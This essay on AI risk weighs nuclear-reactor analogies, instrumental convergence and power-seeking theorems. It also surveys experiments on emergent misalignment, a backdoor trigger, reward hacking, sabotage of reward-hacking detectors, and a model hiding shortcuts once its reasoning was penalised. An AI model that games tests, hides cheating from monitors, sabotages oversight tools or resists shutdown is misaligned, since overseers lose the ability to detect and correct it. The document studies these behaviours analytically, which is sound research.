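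They solved this by mixing hydrogen into the fuel rods, as a compound with zirconium. Hydrogen slows neutrons even better than graphite, but only while it is cool. When a surge heats the fuel, it heats the hydrogen inside almost instantly, and neutrons that bounce off hot hydrogen pick up speed. Faster neutrons split less uranium, and more of them escape into the surrounding water, which is still cold and absorbs some of them. So k falls below 1 within a few thousandths of a second. Hydrogen in the cooling water alone could not do this, because the water warms up too late.

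General Atomic had a working reactor, TRIGA, by 1958. In Web of Stories' *How the warm neutron principle works*, Dyson describes a public demonstration at which Niels Bohr pressed a button and compressed air ejected the controls. The power jumped to 1,000 megawatts, roughly that of a large power station, then fell to around one megawatt within about two milliseconds. Nobody was harmed. Dyson says the laws of physics, not engineering, shut the reactor down. This slightly understates the contribution of Massoud Simnad, the chemist who worked out how to make the fuel, though Dyson credits him too.

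Many TRIGA operators now produce such pulses routinely. According to IAEA training material, uncontrolled prompt criticality should be avoided, but TRIGA operators cause prompt criticality on purpose. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, a reactor that goes 0.65% past critical explodes. That is a fair warning about Fermi's pile or an RBMK, but a TRIGA survives going past the same point, so even the consequence of crossing the margin depends on design.

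An RBMK and a TRIGA obey the same physical laws, and heat changes k in both. The RBMK's design allowed heat to raise k, whereas Teller's group designed the TRIGA so that heat lowers it. A designer can therefore sometimes make a law of nature guarantee safety. Such a guarantee is better than a rule or an alarm because nobody can ignore or disconnect it.

However, it covers only one kind of accident, the runaway reaction, and only in reactors that use this fuel. TRIGAs are also small. The largest run at a steady 16 megawatts, according to General Atomics' *TRIGA® History*, while the Chernobyl reactor could supply 1,000 megawatts of electricity. The RBMK's designers could have reduced the boiling effect by using fuel with more uranium-235, but that fuel cost more. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reports speculation by some analysts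 that Soviet authorities had knowingly given up some safety to save money.

### What kept the pile safe

Yudkowsky and Soares use Chicago Pile-1 to show that the reactor was safe because Fermi understood it, not to show that safe designs exist. It stood in the middle of a large city and had no containment building, thick rulebook or inspectors. They write, "Disaster was avoided by understanding, not by safety theater." Fermi knew that there was a threshold, what lay just beyond it and how the delayed neutrons would slow the chain reaction's growth, so he went slightly past critical and stopped. Inspectors would not have helped if nobody had understood the pile. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers are in that position, because nobody can model an AI system even a fraction as well as Fermi could model his pile.

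They also imagine a scientist who lacks Fermi's theory but notices that the bricks give off more heat when stacked together, and suspects a self-reinforcing process with a threshold somewhere. A colleague objects that the experts can't agree where the threshold is. The scientist replies that this is a reason to stop stacking, because not knowing where the danger begins doesn't make it safe to go on. That seems right as long as there is already good evidence of a threshold, which the warming bricks provide in the story. Part of the disagreement about AI is whether it has a comparable threshold.

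The argument from understanding is strongest as a contrast between reactors and AI. Fermi could predict before the control rod moved that the trace would not level off, whereas OpenAI's staff had to work backwards from the goblins to their cause. But the argument leaves out much of the history.

Fermi's understanding came partly from the pile itself. His team used theory to decide what to measure, then used the measurements to correct their numbers. According to his report, earlier experiments with smaller stacks had given values of k for the uranium and graphite that were probably 0.003 or 0.004 too low. That error is tiny, but it is about half the distance from critical to prompt critical. The team had planned to build a full sphere, and the pile became critical before they finished it. They were in no danger, because they measured every day and had cadmium in the pile well before the critical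 layer.

The pile also had safeguards, though no official had required them. The Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* lists a rod that would drop in automatically if the reaction grew too strong, a man with an axe ready to cut the rope holding up another rod, and a squad on a platform ready to pour a cadmium solution over the pile. The automatic rod dropped in before lunch because someone had set its limit too low. According to Fermi's report, an automatic safety device ended the famous run, although in other accounts Fermi gave the order. He evidently didn't want to depend entirely on being right. But the kind of unknown effect that Yudkowsky and Soares think could have surprised him might have pushed k from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could react, and the man with the axe would have been too slow to stop it.

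Chernobyl suggests that procedure matters as well as understanding. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania found the fault in the control rods in 1983, and the chief design engineer told the other plants about it and said that changes would follow, but none did. Engineers apparently thought the conditions under which the fault mattered would never arise, but three years later nearly all of them occurred together. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had already pointed to weaknesses in the design, but Chernobyl's operators didn't know what had caused it. Knowledge that existed elsewhere in the Soviet Union never reached the people at the controls. Independent reviews, operating limits and regulators with the power to close a plant can get such knowledge to operators, but the IAEA's advisers found all of these missing or weak.

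Reactors also became safer because people tested them hard and learned from failures. According to the IAEA, the evidence for research reactor safety comes mainly from experiments in Idaho and at the TRIGA site in San Diego that deliberately provoked power surges. American operators made far-reaching changes after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. After Chernobyl, Soviet engineers added fixed neutron absorbers to the remaining RBMKs, switched to richer fuel and sped up the emergency rods. Reactor designers did not have to get everything right in 1942, and AI developers might likewise improve their systems by finding and fixing faults.

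This reply assumes that early failures are survivable and that people act on them. Soviet engineers survived the failure of 1975, but they did too little after it and after the discovery of 1983. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a failure with a superhuman AI could kill the people who were supposed to learn from it, so the warning would have to come from tests on weaker systems. Fermi's tests could give such a warning because he knew which number to plot and what it meant when that number approached zero. AI developers also run many tests, but they have no agreed quantity that shows how close a system is to dangerous aims, or whether the next round of training will bring it closer.

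## Arguments that misalignment follows from intelligence itself

If harmful aims came with intelligence itself, no matter how people built it, an argument for AI catastrophe would depend as little on designers' preferences as Szilard's argument did. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several general principles that might support such an argument, some of them years before today's language models existed.

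### Any goal with any intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named two of these principles in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be, meaning the things it wants for their own sake. A highly intelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever.

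The argument starts from Bostrom's definition of intelligence as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, just as a satnav can guide an ambulance or a getaway car. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise what is morally right and want to do it. Bostrom replies that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a system could be superb at planning and lack that understanding.

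The orthogonality thesis shows that a highly intelligent system could have harmful goals, but not that it is likely to. Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy in practice. He adds that if designers can reliably choose a system's goal, they can also predict that the system will pursue it. The thesis therefore removes one reason for optimism, the hope that intelligence brings goodness with it. The goal still depends on the designers, or on chance if they can't control it.

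Bostrom also thought that a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build into a machine than human values. That would make harmful goals more likely, but it is a claim about engineering, and he made it before language models began to learn about human values from text. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad tested GPT-4o with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He asked the model whether, as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model said it would not and explained why. This is good evidence that it understood what people would object to, but weaker evidence about how it would act, because a system can describe the right choice without making it.

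### Means that suit most goals

Bostrom's second principle, *instrumental convergence*, predicts behaviour, which orthogonality alone does not. It builds on two papers that Stephen Omohundro published in 2008. If an agent has a goal that reaches some way into the future and is intelligent enough to see what would help, it will probably try to survive, keep its present goals, improve its own thinking and acquire technology and resources, almost whatever the goal is. For example, a machine built to count grains of sand can't count them if someone switches it off. The agent needn't fear death or love money to behave this way. Bostrom points out that people file tax returns without having a drive to do so, because they want to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other goals.

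Omohundro defined AI "drives" as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so even the original claim left designers room to counteract them. An AI's tendencies also depend heavily on its goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligence that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources would delay the delivery.

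Something can also be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars might help Gallow achieve his ends, he writes, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and he might fail. Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He therefore separates three claims:

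1. Power would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue it.
3. They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

A forecast of catastrophe depends on the third claim, but the usual examples support only the first. To get from the first to the third, someone has to show that the agent would care more about its goal than about anything that might hold it back. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nate Sharadin raises a difficulty even for the first claim. That claim requires an account of what it means to promote a goal, and he doubts that the existing accounts support the frightening conclusion.

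Some people reply that gaining power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence than for a human. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know what the drawbacks would be for a superintelligence without knowing its desires. This addresses only part of the reply, since people also hold back from seeking power because they would probably fail, and a more capable agent is less likely to fail, whatever it wants.

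Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent would protect its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that rationality doesn't require this, because an agent that drops its goal of counting sand isn't neglecting the means to any goal it still has. Gallow comes closer to Bostrom's view. He describes an agent that can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or accept new desires that will lead it to take the first prize. Two of the three possible results require the agent to keep its desires, so if each result is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps them two times out of three.

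These two conclusions are compatible. An agent may do nothing irrational when its goals change. But if it can decide beforehand, while its present goals guide the decision, it is still likely to avoid the change.

### One ending and three open outcomes

Several researchers have tried to turn instrumental convergence into a theorem. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues (2019). They study an agent that moves step by step through a finite set of states, each of which gives it a reward. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. They ask which actions optimal policies tend to take when the rewards are unknown.

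A small example shows how the reasoning works. Suppose that an agent has two actions. *Stop* ends the game in a state S, where the agent remains for good. *Continue* lets the agent choose one of three other states, A, B or C, and remain there. The four states carry rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. There are

4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders

and the agent stops only if S carries the 4. That happens in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 of the orders. In the other 18 the agent continues. If all the orders are equally likely, the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of 18 ÷ 24 = 75%.

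The result comes from symmetry. The largest reward is equally likely to be at any of the four outcomes, and the agent can reach three of them by continuing but only one by stopping. The example doesn't assume that the agent fears shutdown. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the best reward an agent can reach, averaged over possible rewards. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, S averages 0.5, while the best of A, B and C averages 0.75. So continuing also gives the agent more power.

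The theorems extend this to much larger settings. If one action's options include a copy of everything another action offers, then at least half of the ways to shuffle any set of rewards make the first action at least as good as the second. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward also tends not to end up in any particular final state, such as shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, most possible reward functions make it best to avoid the ghosts, even though few resemble the game's real scoring.

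The result is not true by definition, though critics sometimes suspect it is. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one route leads to three final states and another leads more directly to two of them. The first route gives the agent more power (0.75 against 0.67), but it is optimal only a third of the time, when the best state is the one the shorter route can't reach.

### What training does to the count

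The word "most" in these theorems refers to ways of shuffling the rewards, but developers don't shuffle rewards. Suppose they train agents in the small example to accept shutdown, and nine in ten end up valuing S above everything else. The table compares these trained agents with agents whose goals are spread evenly.

| Outcomes that continuing leaves open | Chance of avoiding shutdown, goals spread evenly | Chance of avoiding shutdown, after this training |
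|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 10% |
| 99 | 99% | 10% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 10% |

Each extra outcome makes shutdown less likely when goals are evenly spread, but makes no difference after the training. The theorem doesn't predict what the trained agents do, although it holds in both columns, since most reshufflings of any agent's rewards would still favour continuing.

Turner and colleagues write that, without other information, people should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power. But they say people do have other information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that doing so may be hard, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

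Training could also make matters worse than an even spread of goals would. Developers mostly train agents to complete tasks, and an agent can complete few tasks once it is switched off. If all the agents in the example wanted A, B or C, they would all continue.

Thorstad illustrates the problem with an old lady crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those two numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he was ever close to doing so. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most ways of shuffling his values among them would favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one. His values came from his upbringing and his capacity to learn what matters, neither of which assigns values by shuffling them.

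He also shows that the count depends on how the modeller divides the possibilities into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either developers could make AI safe by adding a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard the whole network as much the same as shutdown. The second is far more plausible, and if it is right, we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states on each side.

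Turner has since warned against another of the paper's mistakes, treating reward as the thing a trained system tries to get. The system may instead pursue something that only coincided with reward during training, as the game-playing agent did when it ran to the coin's old location, or it may not pursue any one thing consistently. Turner still thinks such theorems are informative about decision-makers that care about outcomes, but considers the usual worries about "utility maximization" subtly misguided.

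An agent might also avoid shutdown without trying to take over. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad points out that an agent that wants to be in a good position to achieve its goals may have benign goals, such as saving the whales.

### If goals really were random

Even if goals were spread evenly, it is unclear how much would follow. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are picked at random from all possible desires. He proves that, when it chooses between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. When it has more than two acts to choose from or makes a series of decisions, he finds that it leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

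The last of these matches Turner's result. Suppose Sia is offered five prizes, one a day, and taking one ends the game. The first prize is her favourite only one time in five, so she has an 80% chance of waiting. But a bias towards more choices can also favour risking death. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Since playing leads to more possible choices, random desires favour playing.

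It is also unclear whether killing everyone would give Sia more choices, because other people's actions force decisions on her. And a choice can be unlikely even if it is more likely than others. Gallow notes that people who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone picks either. He concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to the view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

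Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the original idea. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose one position over another if it offers everything the other does and something extra. If the new position improves on the old one in every direction, the agent will even accept some risk to reach it. Surviving, learning more and acquiring money can all improve an agent's position in this way.

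Real choices usually involve trade-offs, however, and then the prediction can fail. Tarsney proves this with an example that has four possible outcomes. A *veto* lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A *boost* lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, valuing three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, expects 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost, so it takes the veto. An agent that is hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, expects 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost, so it takes the boost. Predicting which option a random agent will probably take therefore requires knowing how common each type is.

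The exception is an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. Such power would let it bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, so it would do nearly as well as possible by its own standards, whatever they were. Tarsney therefore expects such power to tempt most agents of the kind he studies, unless they already have good prospects or seeking it has very serious drawbacks. He thinks the theorems may predict relatively little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and even the strongest can't get everything.

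This is the version of instrumental convergence that best fits Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, since they imagine a system that could defeat all of humanity. It still depends on the agent's goals. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random or nearly random goals, and he leaves open that their values might make them avoid power or use it well. But he points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

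### Must a capable agent maximise something?

All these results are about agents that maximise reward or expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability. If every capable agent had to maximise expected utility, the results would at least apply to every capable AI system, whoever designed it.

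The usual argument that intelligent agents will maximise expected utility is that agents that don't can be led through a series of trades that is sure to lose them money. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap one fruit for another it prefers. A trader can keep offering it the fruit it prefers to the one it has, and collect a penny each time. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to rank apples above themselves. Yudkowsky has argued that strong optimisation would remove sure losses of this kind, and so would produce agents that act as if they maximised expected utility. Tarsney assumes in his proofs that agents act this way, but he is sceptical of the argument.

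The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that the theorems people cite for this conclusion don't show it. The most famous, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that agents whose preferences meet certain conditions act as if they maximised expected utility. It doesn't show that an agent that breaks the conditions will lose anything.

One of the conditions is completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equally good. Many people's preferences are incomplete. Someone may have no preference between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo, and still have none if the Rome holiday comes with €10 in cash. If they had found the two holidays exactly equally good, the €10 would have made them prefer Rome.

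A trader could try to exploit this by offering Oslo in exchange for Rome with €10, and then Rome alone in exchange for Oslo. Someone who accepted both swaps would lose €10. An agent can avoid this loss by never taking an option that is worse than one it already turned down, even if no utility function describes its preferences. Thornley has suggested using such gaps to design agents that have no preference about whether they shut down sooner or later.

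Training might still push systems towards complete preferences for some other reason, but that would be a fact about training, not a consequence of the theorems. An agent that maximises expected utility needn't be dangerous either, because the theorems don't restrict which utility function its designers choose. For example, a machine that always lets people switch it off acts as if it maximised a function that assigns 1 to every history in which it complies and 0 to every other.

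### Counting the goals that fit

According to the *counting argument*, a trained system probably has a goal that would not lead it to behave well in every situation outside training. Training covers only some of the situations a system will meet, so many different goals would lead it to behave well in training, but few of them would also lead it to behave well everywhere else. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming, in which an AI system pretends to be aligned so that it can gain power later, discusses a version of this argument. In this version, almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to behave well until training is over.

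Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that training does not sample evenly from the possibilities, and that similar reasoning leads to a conclusion that everyone knows is false. Imagine a network that has to answer yes or no to 1,000 questions, 500 of which appear in its training. There are

2⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁵⁰

ways to answer the other 500, and only one of them is completely right. If training picked evenly among them, the network would do no better on new questions than someone tossing a coin. In practice, trained networks often answer new questions well, which is why people find them useful. So training must strongly favour some ways of fitting the data over others.

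Defenders of the argument can reply that Belrose and Pope should count settings of the weights, not patterns of answers, because training adjusts weights. A simple pattern may correspond to far more settings than a complicated one does. That would explain why networks do well on new questions, but it wouldn't show that they acquire the right goals, because a wrong goal can be about as simple as the right one, as it was in the coin game.

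This reply still leaves reason to worry, but it undermines the original counting argument. Once simplicity matters, the number of bad goals no longer shows that a bad goal is likely, and someone has to find out which goals training favours. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser form of the argument. He reasons that so many goals would lead to scheming that nobody should dismiss the possibility without a specific reason to think training avoids them. This is a good reason to look for evidence, but it doesn't justify expecting a model to scheme.

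### Does conflict lead to destruction?

A recent exchange in the journal *Philosophy of AI* was partly about whether very powerful AI systems would destroy humanity if training gave them goals that conflict with people's. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne had described four main ways humanity might survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. They argued that each faces serious difficulties.

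In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc responds to the concern that AI systems will come into conflict with humans because they will work for some people against others. He argues that nation-states also pursue long-term goals, favour their own citizens and come into conflict with other people, yet nobody would treat that alone as a strong reason to expect states to destroy humanity. A forecaster would also want a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons together with facts about the people who control them.

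Svarc thinks instrumental convergence doesn't supply the mechanism. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but more power isn't always in his interest. To predict destruction, someone would have to defend the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI system's best chance of getting what it wants, all things considered, is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity.

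Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to both points but give two replies. States keep the peace partly through deterrence, which works only between roughly comparable powers, and humans might be unable to deter a superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues are also considering a period of thousands of years, over which states might well cause a catastrophe too. Small risks add up over that long, and a constant 0.1% chance of disaster each year comes to about 63% over a thousand years.

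The point about deterrence is a good one, but the absence of deterrence removes a restraint on harming people without supplying a motive to harm them. A state may spare a weaker neighbour because it fears retaliation, or because its leaders care at least a little about the people who live there. An AI system that cared a little about people might likewise spare them even if it had nothing to fear.

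However, Cappelen and colleagues define destruction more broadly than extinction. According to Svarc, their definition also includes most people dying over thousands of years, or humans losing control of their own destiny. Svarc's comparison with states is less comforting under that definition, because empires have often taken weaker peoples' independence without exterminating them.

Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that the argument from instrumental convergence gets stronger if AI systems live in hostile conditions, where people constantly replace them, take the products of their labour and frustrate their goals. They calculate the resulting risk by multiplying three probabilities: that an AI system seeks power and self-preservation, that people treat it very badly, and that catastrophe follows if both happen. If these were 50%, 30% and 20%, for example, the risk would be 3%. They claim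 only that such considerations lower the probability of successful alignment by a few percentage points. This risk is far from a law of intelligence, because the second factor depends on how people choose to behave and the first depends partly on how they train the system.

### Conditional laws

Some regularities still hold no matter who builds the system. An agent that wants some outcome in the distant future has a reason to keep operating, unless someone else will bring that outcome about anyway. If it wants the outcome more than anything that pursuing it would damage, and could gain near-absolute power with little effort or risk, it has a reason to take that power. Developers can't change these regularities by wanting them to be different, just as engineers couldn't change Szilard's conditional claim about chain reactions.

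Szilard's conditional became dangerous only because an element that satisfied it existed. The corresponding question here is whether developers will build an agent that cares that strongly about distant outcomes and has such an opportunity. Tarsney thinks developers will probably choose to build systems that pursue goals more and more independently, because such systems can do work that people now do. How strongly those systems hold their goals, and what else they care about, depends on what training does to them.

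## How far an AI system's aims depend on its training

If some kinds of agent would not seize power, developers could build those kinds. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that they will. Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016) quotes a half-joking post in which LeCun wrote that a robot takeover would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes and ridiculously bad design". He compared it to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off. A comment on *transcript and brief response to twitter conversation* quotes a blunter version of his argument, in which intelligent systems "would have to be specifically designed" to take over and developers will obviously design them not to.

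In his interview with TIME, LeCun compared AI to the turbojet. He said nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet, skipped the tests and put a thousand people on board. Engineers spent decades making airliners safe, and few outsiders could follow an explanation of how they did it. LeCun said anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a jet engine to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes real expertise. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error that made airliners safe.

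LeCun also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. He says orangutans are clever but not social, and have no wish to dominate anybody. Bostrom's instrumental convergence doesn't rely on such a desire, though, because a system could seek power merely as a means to another goal.

LeCun gives his current view in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with Manyika, a Google executive. LeCun, who now chairs AMI Labs, says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day match human intelligence in every domain. He thinks this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs and that enlarging today's language models won't be enough. He expects AI to remain a tool for a long time, like a staff of diligent research assistants. He says "we will still be their boss" even if they are better at science than the scientists, because people use such tools to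 help themselves and will keep directing them. That is a good reason for people to want to stay in charge, but it doesn't show that a system with unintended aims would accept their direction.

### Safe by construction

In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) asks for AI systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". He does not claim that today's language models meet this standard, and in a talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he says that they rely on fine-tuning. He tells Manyika that experts can write model answers to common questions and train a system on them, but people will always ask something the training didn't cover, and the system may then produce nonsense. Safety training has the same problem, since a model that has learned to refuse a thousand dangerous requests may not refuse a new one.

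He wants to replace language models with systems that plan. Such a system would use a *world model* to predict what each possible action would lead to, and would search for a series of actions that reaches its objective. Guardrails would rule out any plan with a forbidden result. Because the system would check the guardrails every time it chose a plan, they would apply in situations nobody had thought of during training.

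However, the system can check only the results it predicts. Suppose its world model wrongly predicts a harmless result for one harmful plan in 10,000. If the system considers a million harmful plans, about 100 will look harmless. If any of those also achieves the objective better than every harmless plan, the system will choose a harmful plan while obeying its guardrails exactly as written. A more thorough search makes this more likely because it turns up more harmful plans that the world model misjudges.

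Someone also has to write the guardrails. LeCun told TIME that this is less difficult than people think, because it resembles writing laws for people. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use the same comparison in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* to argue the opposite. Nobody knows how to write laws without loopholes, and people who would gain from a loophole work hard to find one. Laws work as well as they do partly because courts can interpret them and legislators can amend them after someone finds a gap. Engineers could amend guardrails too, but only if they noticed the problem and still controlled the system.

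A reply to LeCun, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that nobody yet knows how to write a built-in objective that gives strong reason to expect a system capable of human-level research to be controllable. It adds that LeCun's sketch of such an objective would probably produce a system that tried to escape human control. In a 2025 session that Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises, LeCun said the risk is on a par with that of flying if engineers do their work properly. The disagreement is about whether anyone yet knows how to do that work properly.

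LeCun is right that nobody has to build an unsafe design. But companies are selling language models now, and he agrees that these models' good behaviour depends on training.

### Changing one thing at a time

The best way to find out how much a training choice matters is to change it and keep everything else the same. Betley and colleagues did this with GPT-4o. They trained it on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and received code with an undisclosed security flaw. Then they asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Such answers almost disappeared when the users in the training examples said they wanted flawed code for a computer security class.

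The code can't explain the difference, because it was the same in both versions. A plausible explanation is that training strengthens whatever general pattern fits the examples. Slipping a flaw into the code of someone who asked for help fits a malicious character, whereas giving a teacher the flawed code they requested fits a helpful one. The result also depends on the model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, found the effect strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

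Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) tested a similar idea in more realistic training. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program quit early with a code that the testing software treats as success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where they knew cheating was possible. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the software 12% of the time.

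The researchers then repeated the training with an extra line of instructions telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The extra line therefore changed what else the model learned from cheating. Similarly, boxers spend years hitting people in the ring, where the rules allow it, and this doesn't usually teach them to hit people in the street.

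The third example began with a mistake at Google. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this reasoning to check for cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small, and its results did not go into any product.

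During the run, words connected with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If cheating itself also increased by 26%, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the scoring ignored the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The model could avoid the penalty by writing less about its shortcuts, whether or not it took fewer. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

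These small changes had large effects. The counting argument does not establish which of the many patterns that fit the training data a model will learn, and in these studies much of the difference came from a stated reason or a single line of instructions. None of the studies measured aims directly. A model that writes about enslaving humanity when asked a question may have no tendency to attempt it, although sabotaging software is harder to dismiss as mere words.

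It's less clear that developers can foresee such effects. Betley and colleagues were surprised by theirs, and nobody at Google chose to apply the penalty to the reasoning. The Anthropic study is more encouraging. Its researchers had an explanation of why cheating might spread to other behaviour, used it to devise a remedy, and found that the remedy mostly worked. But the remedy requires developers to tell the model during training that cheating is fine, even though they disapprove of it, and few people would have guessed that without doing the experiments.

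A remedy can also seem to work better than it does. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only in certain contexts. Betley and colleagues had already created an extreme case on purpose by training a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain marker. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the marker was present and almost never when it was absent. Testers who didn't know about the marker would have thought the model was safe.

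*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report finding that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. How reassuring this is depends on how the testers looked for cheating. At Google, a tester who only searched the model's reasoning for suspicious words would have recorded a 61% improvement.

Nobody can yet check whether these remedies would work on much more capable systems. The effect of the extra line in Anthropic's experiment depends on how the model interprets its instructions, and a more capable model might interpret them differently. It might also be better at recognising when people are testing it. But if models generalise from the character their training examples suggest, a more capable model might recognise the intended character more accurately. The experiments don't show which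 of these effects matters more.

### Why language models make things up

Some people argue that language models will always have certain faults, no matter how developers train them. The best-studied example is *hallucination*, in which a model states a plausible falsehood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

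Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argued that nothing can completely eliminate the problem. Their proof lists models and questions, then chooses a correct answer to each question that contradicts one of the models. A small version looks like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
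| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

The correct answers are the opposites of the entries in bold, so every model gets at least one question wrong. The method also works for an infinite list of models, and a variation makes each of them wrong on infinitely many questions. Better data or a different kind of network wouldn't help, because the improved model would also be on the list.

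Xu and colleagues, however, choose the facts in their proof to contradict the models, and real facts such as Kalai's birthday aren't chosen that way. The proof shows that no model can be right under every possible set of facts, which is a much weaker claim than that every model must get many real questions wrong. Xu and colleagues also allow only one correct answer to each question, so a model that replies "I don't know" counts as hallucinating unless that is the correct answer.

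Even infinitely many errors can be unimportant if people rarely encounter them. Suppose that half of the questions people ask are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three words long, and so on. A model that failed on every question longer than 30 words would fail on infinitely many questions, but only about one in a billion of the questions people asked would be that long. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that with a suitable algorithm and enough good data, developers can make the probability of hallucination as small as they like. They conclude that when hallucination causes trouble in practice, the data or the algorithm is to blame. But their proof assumes nothing about how language is structured, so it could require far more data than anyone could collect.

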